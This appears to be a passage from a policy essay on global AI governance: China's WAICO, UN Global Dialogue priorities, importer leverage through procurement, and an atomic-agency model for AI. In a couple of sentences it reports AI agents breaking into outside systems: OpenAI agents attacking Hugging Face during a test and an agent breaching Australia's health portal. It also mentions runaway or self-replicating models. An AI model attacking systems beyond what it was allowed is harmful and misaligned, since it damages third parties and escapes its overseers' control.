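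China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a year later representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. By 9 November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, though a spokesman quoted by Xinhua still spoke of getting it up and running. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru.

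WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. The RCC's list doesn't include inspections or accident response. The day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. If the 134 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN shared these places equally, each would get seven or eight a year.

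When a journalist asked how WAICO relates to the UN's own AI bodies, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China was committed to advancing AI governance under the UN framework, but he did not explain which body would do what (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). Guterres seemed untroubled, and he attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had launched in 2023 (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). He also told the Shanghai audience that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

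Brookings reports that speakers at a July meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI considered WAICO more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western and few African participants. However, ten African countries had signed, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), so the speakers may have meant that few African countries had sent senior people.

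It is too early to say whether WAICO will compete with the UN. If it only runs courses, it will add to what UN agencies already do. If it writes standards for testing models, companies in 38 countries might follow a Shanghai standard before the Global Dialogue has discussed one. Americans who see the UN as open to authoritarian influence would find a Shanghai standard even harder to accept than a UN one.

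### What governments put first

The consultations before the Global Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

A ranking doesn't show how strongly people feel, so a ministry that puts capacity first and safety a close second looks the same as one with no interest in safety. The order still matters because governments will hold the consultations on "common understandings" for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. Civil society groups and scientists can submit papers but will not have a vote.

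The UN also has much more experience with development than with preventing AI disasters. On the second day in Geneva, a UNESCO official counted 623 AI capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, only 87 of which involved more than one body, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. International forums used to divide the work. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Bletchley Park summit concentrated on extreme risks, which complemented work by the UN, the OECD and others on how AI affects societies and who benefits.

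Extreme risks will therefore probably reach the UN agenda most easily as part of capacity-building. A government seeking help to set up an AI agency could ask for staff who can test models in its own languages, where the UN Panel found safeguards weaker. It could also ask for training to recognise an intrusion by an AI agent, or for software to screen DNA orders. Each kind of help fits what governments ranked first and would also reduce a grave danger.

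The European Union's statement, published as EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), left room for this. It said that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness", but only in one sentence of a long speech that also covered children, energy and artists' pay.

This approach can prepare a country to withstand a dangerous model, but it cannot stop a company from building one. Training courses, for example, cannot implement a red line on AI self-replication.

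### Whether importing countries have leverage

Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, believes that countries without frontier developers have considerable power over countries that have them. The group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), launched in Geneva on the first day of the Global Dialogue, calls this idea "demand-side governance". Demand-side rules apply where people use an AI system, whereas most AI rules apply to the developer in the country where it works.

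Suppose Brazil required every AI system sold to its banks and ministries to carry a certificate from independent testers who had checked whether it would help with cyberattacks. A developer would have to get the certificate or lose those customers, whatever California law required. Other countries could apply similar pressure through public procurement, insurance requirements or their investments in data centres. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* adds energy to the list, since a country with cheap electricity can set conditions for the data centres that use it.

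Strategic Foresight Group proposes coordinating these powers through a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The Compact would set minimum safeguards against AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and against irreversible loss of control, without creating a central regulator. The think tank believes this is achievable because the United States, China, the EU, India and four other countries are already converging on similar measures.

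The evidence of convergence is stronger for shared fears than for shared legal duties. A supportive commentary on the GCSP website notes that South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both use a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ computing operations in training to identify the most advanced models, and that New York requires developers to report safety incidents within about 72 hours. But it concedes that the legal instruments are often incompatible. The Korean measure is a statute, the Chinese one is guidance, and the American bill with a similar threshold is still a discussion draft. GCSP co-hosted the report's launch, but GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) disclaims responsibility for the report's accuracy.

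Large markets do have leverage over ordinary commercial products, because a developer that wants to sell to their hospitals and banks has to meet their conditions. But even the richest importers can find it hard to impose such conditions. In summer 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. Those rules mostly cover areas such as recruitment and credit rather than pathogens, but Brazil or South Africa would have fewer officials to write and enforce their own.

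Buyers also need to be able to refuse a product, and governments that fear being cut off from it are badly placed to threaten that. In June several governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Participants in the Forum for Cooperation on AI said that, after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

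Competition between American and Chinese suppliers gives importers back some of that power. Some firms already turn to Chinese models when American ones are too expensive or hard to get. But buyers can just as easily use competition to demand lower prices as safer models, and if one country alone asks for costly tests, suppliers may serve its neighbours first. To get safer models, importers would have to act together, as Strategic Foresight Group proposes.

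Energy gives countries such as the United Arab Emirates less leverage than it seems to. The UAE can set conditions for data centres in its territory, but about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known clusters is in the United States and China.

The argument is weakest for the two dangers the Compact is meant to prevent. A terrorist who downloads an open-weight model bypasses procurement. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so no importing country could have stopped them by refusing to buy the product. Strategic Foresight Group cites the spread of open-weight models as a reason that rules for developers are not enough, but it also weakens rules for buyers. Importers could still make careful testing commercially worthwhile, and a company that builds good tests for its customers might also use them on unreleased models.

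### An atomic agency for AI

A delegate in the corridor at the UNIDIR conference told Edelman that the world needed an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. The IAEA, whose head spoke at the conference, began work in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, and inspectors measure the stocks, attach seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the records. If the figures do not match, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

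*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, sketches something similar for AI. A council would make political decisions with the help of a scientific commission, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. Members would ban AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until they had sufficient safety measures. A core group of countries could start, but the rules should eventually apply to everyone.

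The IAEA's bargain would carry over well to AI. Countries accept inspections in return for help with peaceful technology, which suits governments that put capacity-building first. WAICO offers similar help but does not require inspections.

The nuclear system for reporting accidents would also transfer to AI. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to warn its neighbours, directly or through the IAEA, of a radioactive release that could cross a border. An AI agency could run a similar system for runaway agents, which would give all countries the warnings that the incident channel offers to two.

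Counting material would work much less well for AI. Inspectors can notice when plutonium is stolen because the store has less of it, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium, because few factories make them and large clusters are hard to hide. But inspectors who count chips do not learn what the chips are computing, and a finished model can run in places they never visit.

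Another difference, according to Edelman, is that AI is largely a private invention and no state has a monopoly on it. Intergovernmental bodies generally do not invite companies, yet an AI inspector would need the companies' test results and probably their trade secrets.

The IAEA is also a poor model for AI because its strictest rules apply to the wrong countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect Brazil and South Africa but exempt the countries that build most frontier models. It would instead have to start with the states that have the fewest obligations to the IAEA, and one of them has just voted against a panel that has no inspection powers.

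An international agency can also take years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it was established in July 1957. At the pace the UN Panel cites, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete would double six to ten times over such a period. Edelman doubts that international organisations can keep up with a technology that national governments already struggle to follow. A small office that receives accident reports could open much sooner than an inspectorate, and would not require any company to reveal how its models work.

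### How the two routes affect each other

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows one way to combine direct talks with a wider forum, since the superpowers drafted it first and other countries still changed its terms. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that the obligations were one-sided, and the final text of 1968 also committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Many of those countries complain that the nuclear powers never kept that promise, but the treaty now has more than 190 parties.

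In cybersecurity, the UN came first. Edelman spent years in a UN group of governmental experts on the subject, whose ideas governments could adopt or ignore. In July 2015 one such group, with American and Chinese members, recommended norms for state behavior online. Barack Obama and Xi welcomed its report that September, during the same visit that produced the pledge on commercial theft. The UN had given them wording that experts from both countries had already accepted. The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017, so the method depends on how well the powers are getting along.

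The record on AI itself is thinner. Edelman and Xiao Qian's joint appearance at UNIDIR, for example, led to no publicly known decision.

Rivalry got in the way more clearly at the Global Dialogue in July. Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap open-source models as a public good, according to TNW. Each was addressing the developing countries it hoped to win over. Neither argument would help delegates decide what to do about a model that escapes its developer's control.

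The two powers are also recruiting countries to their own initiatives. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June summit, and three weeks later WAICO had 29. Some participants in the Forum for Cooperation on AI feared that the two initiatives would make AI governance look like a choice between two camps. Not all smaller countries have treated it that way so far. Kazakhstan joined both within a month. El Salvador and Costa Rica joined Pax Silica, although El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue and Costa Rica had helped negotiate its terms.

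The forum's participants expected little from the UN General Assembly in September unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. That cooperation could start with the incident channel. If the two governments agree on what counts as an incident, the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue could present the definition to everyone else in New York in May, and other countries could ask to receive the same warnings.

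They have reason to ask, because Australia is not part of the channel even though an OpenAI agent breached its health portal. As an American ally, Australia can at least expect Washington to inform it, but a country without such an alliance might learn about the next breach from the news.
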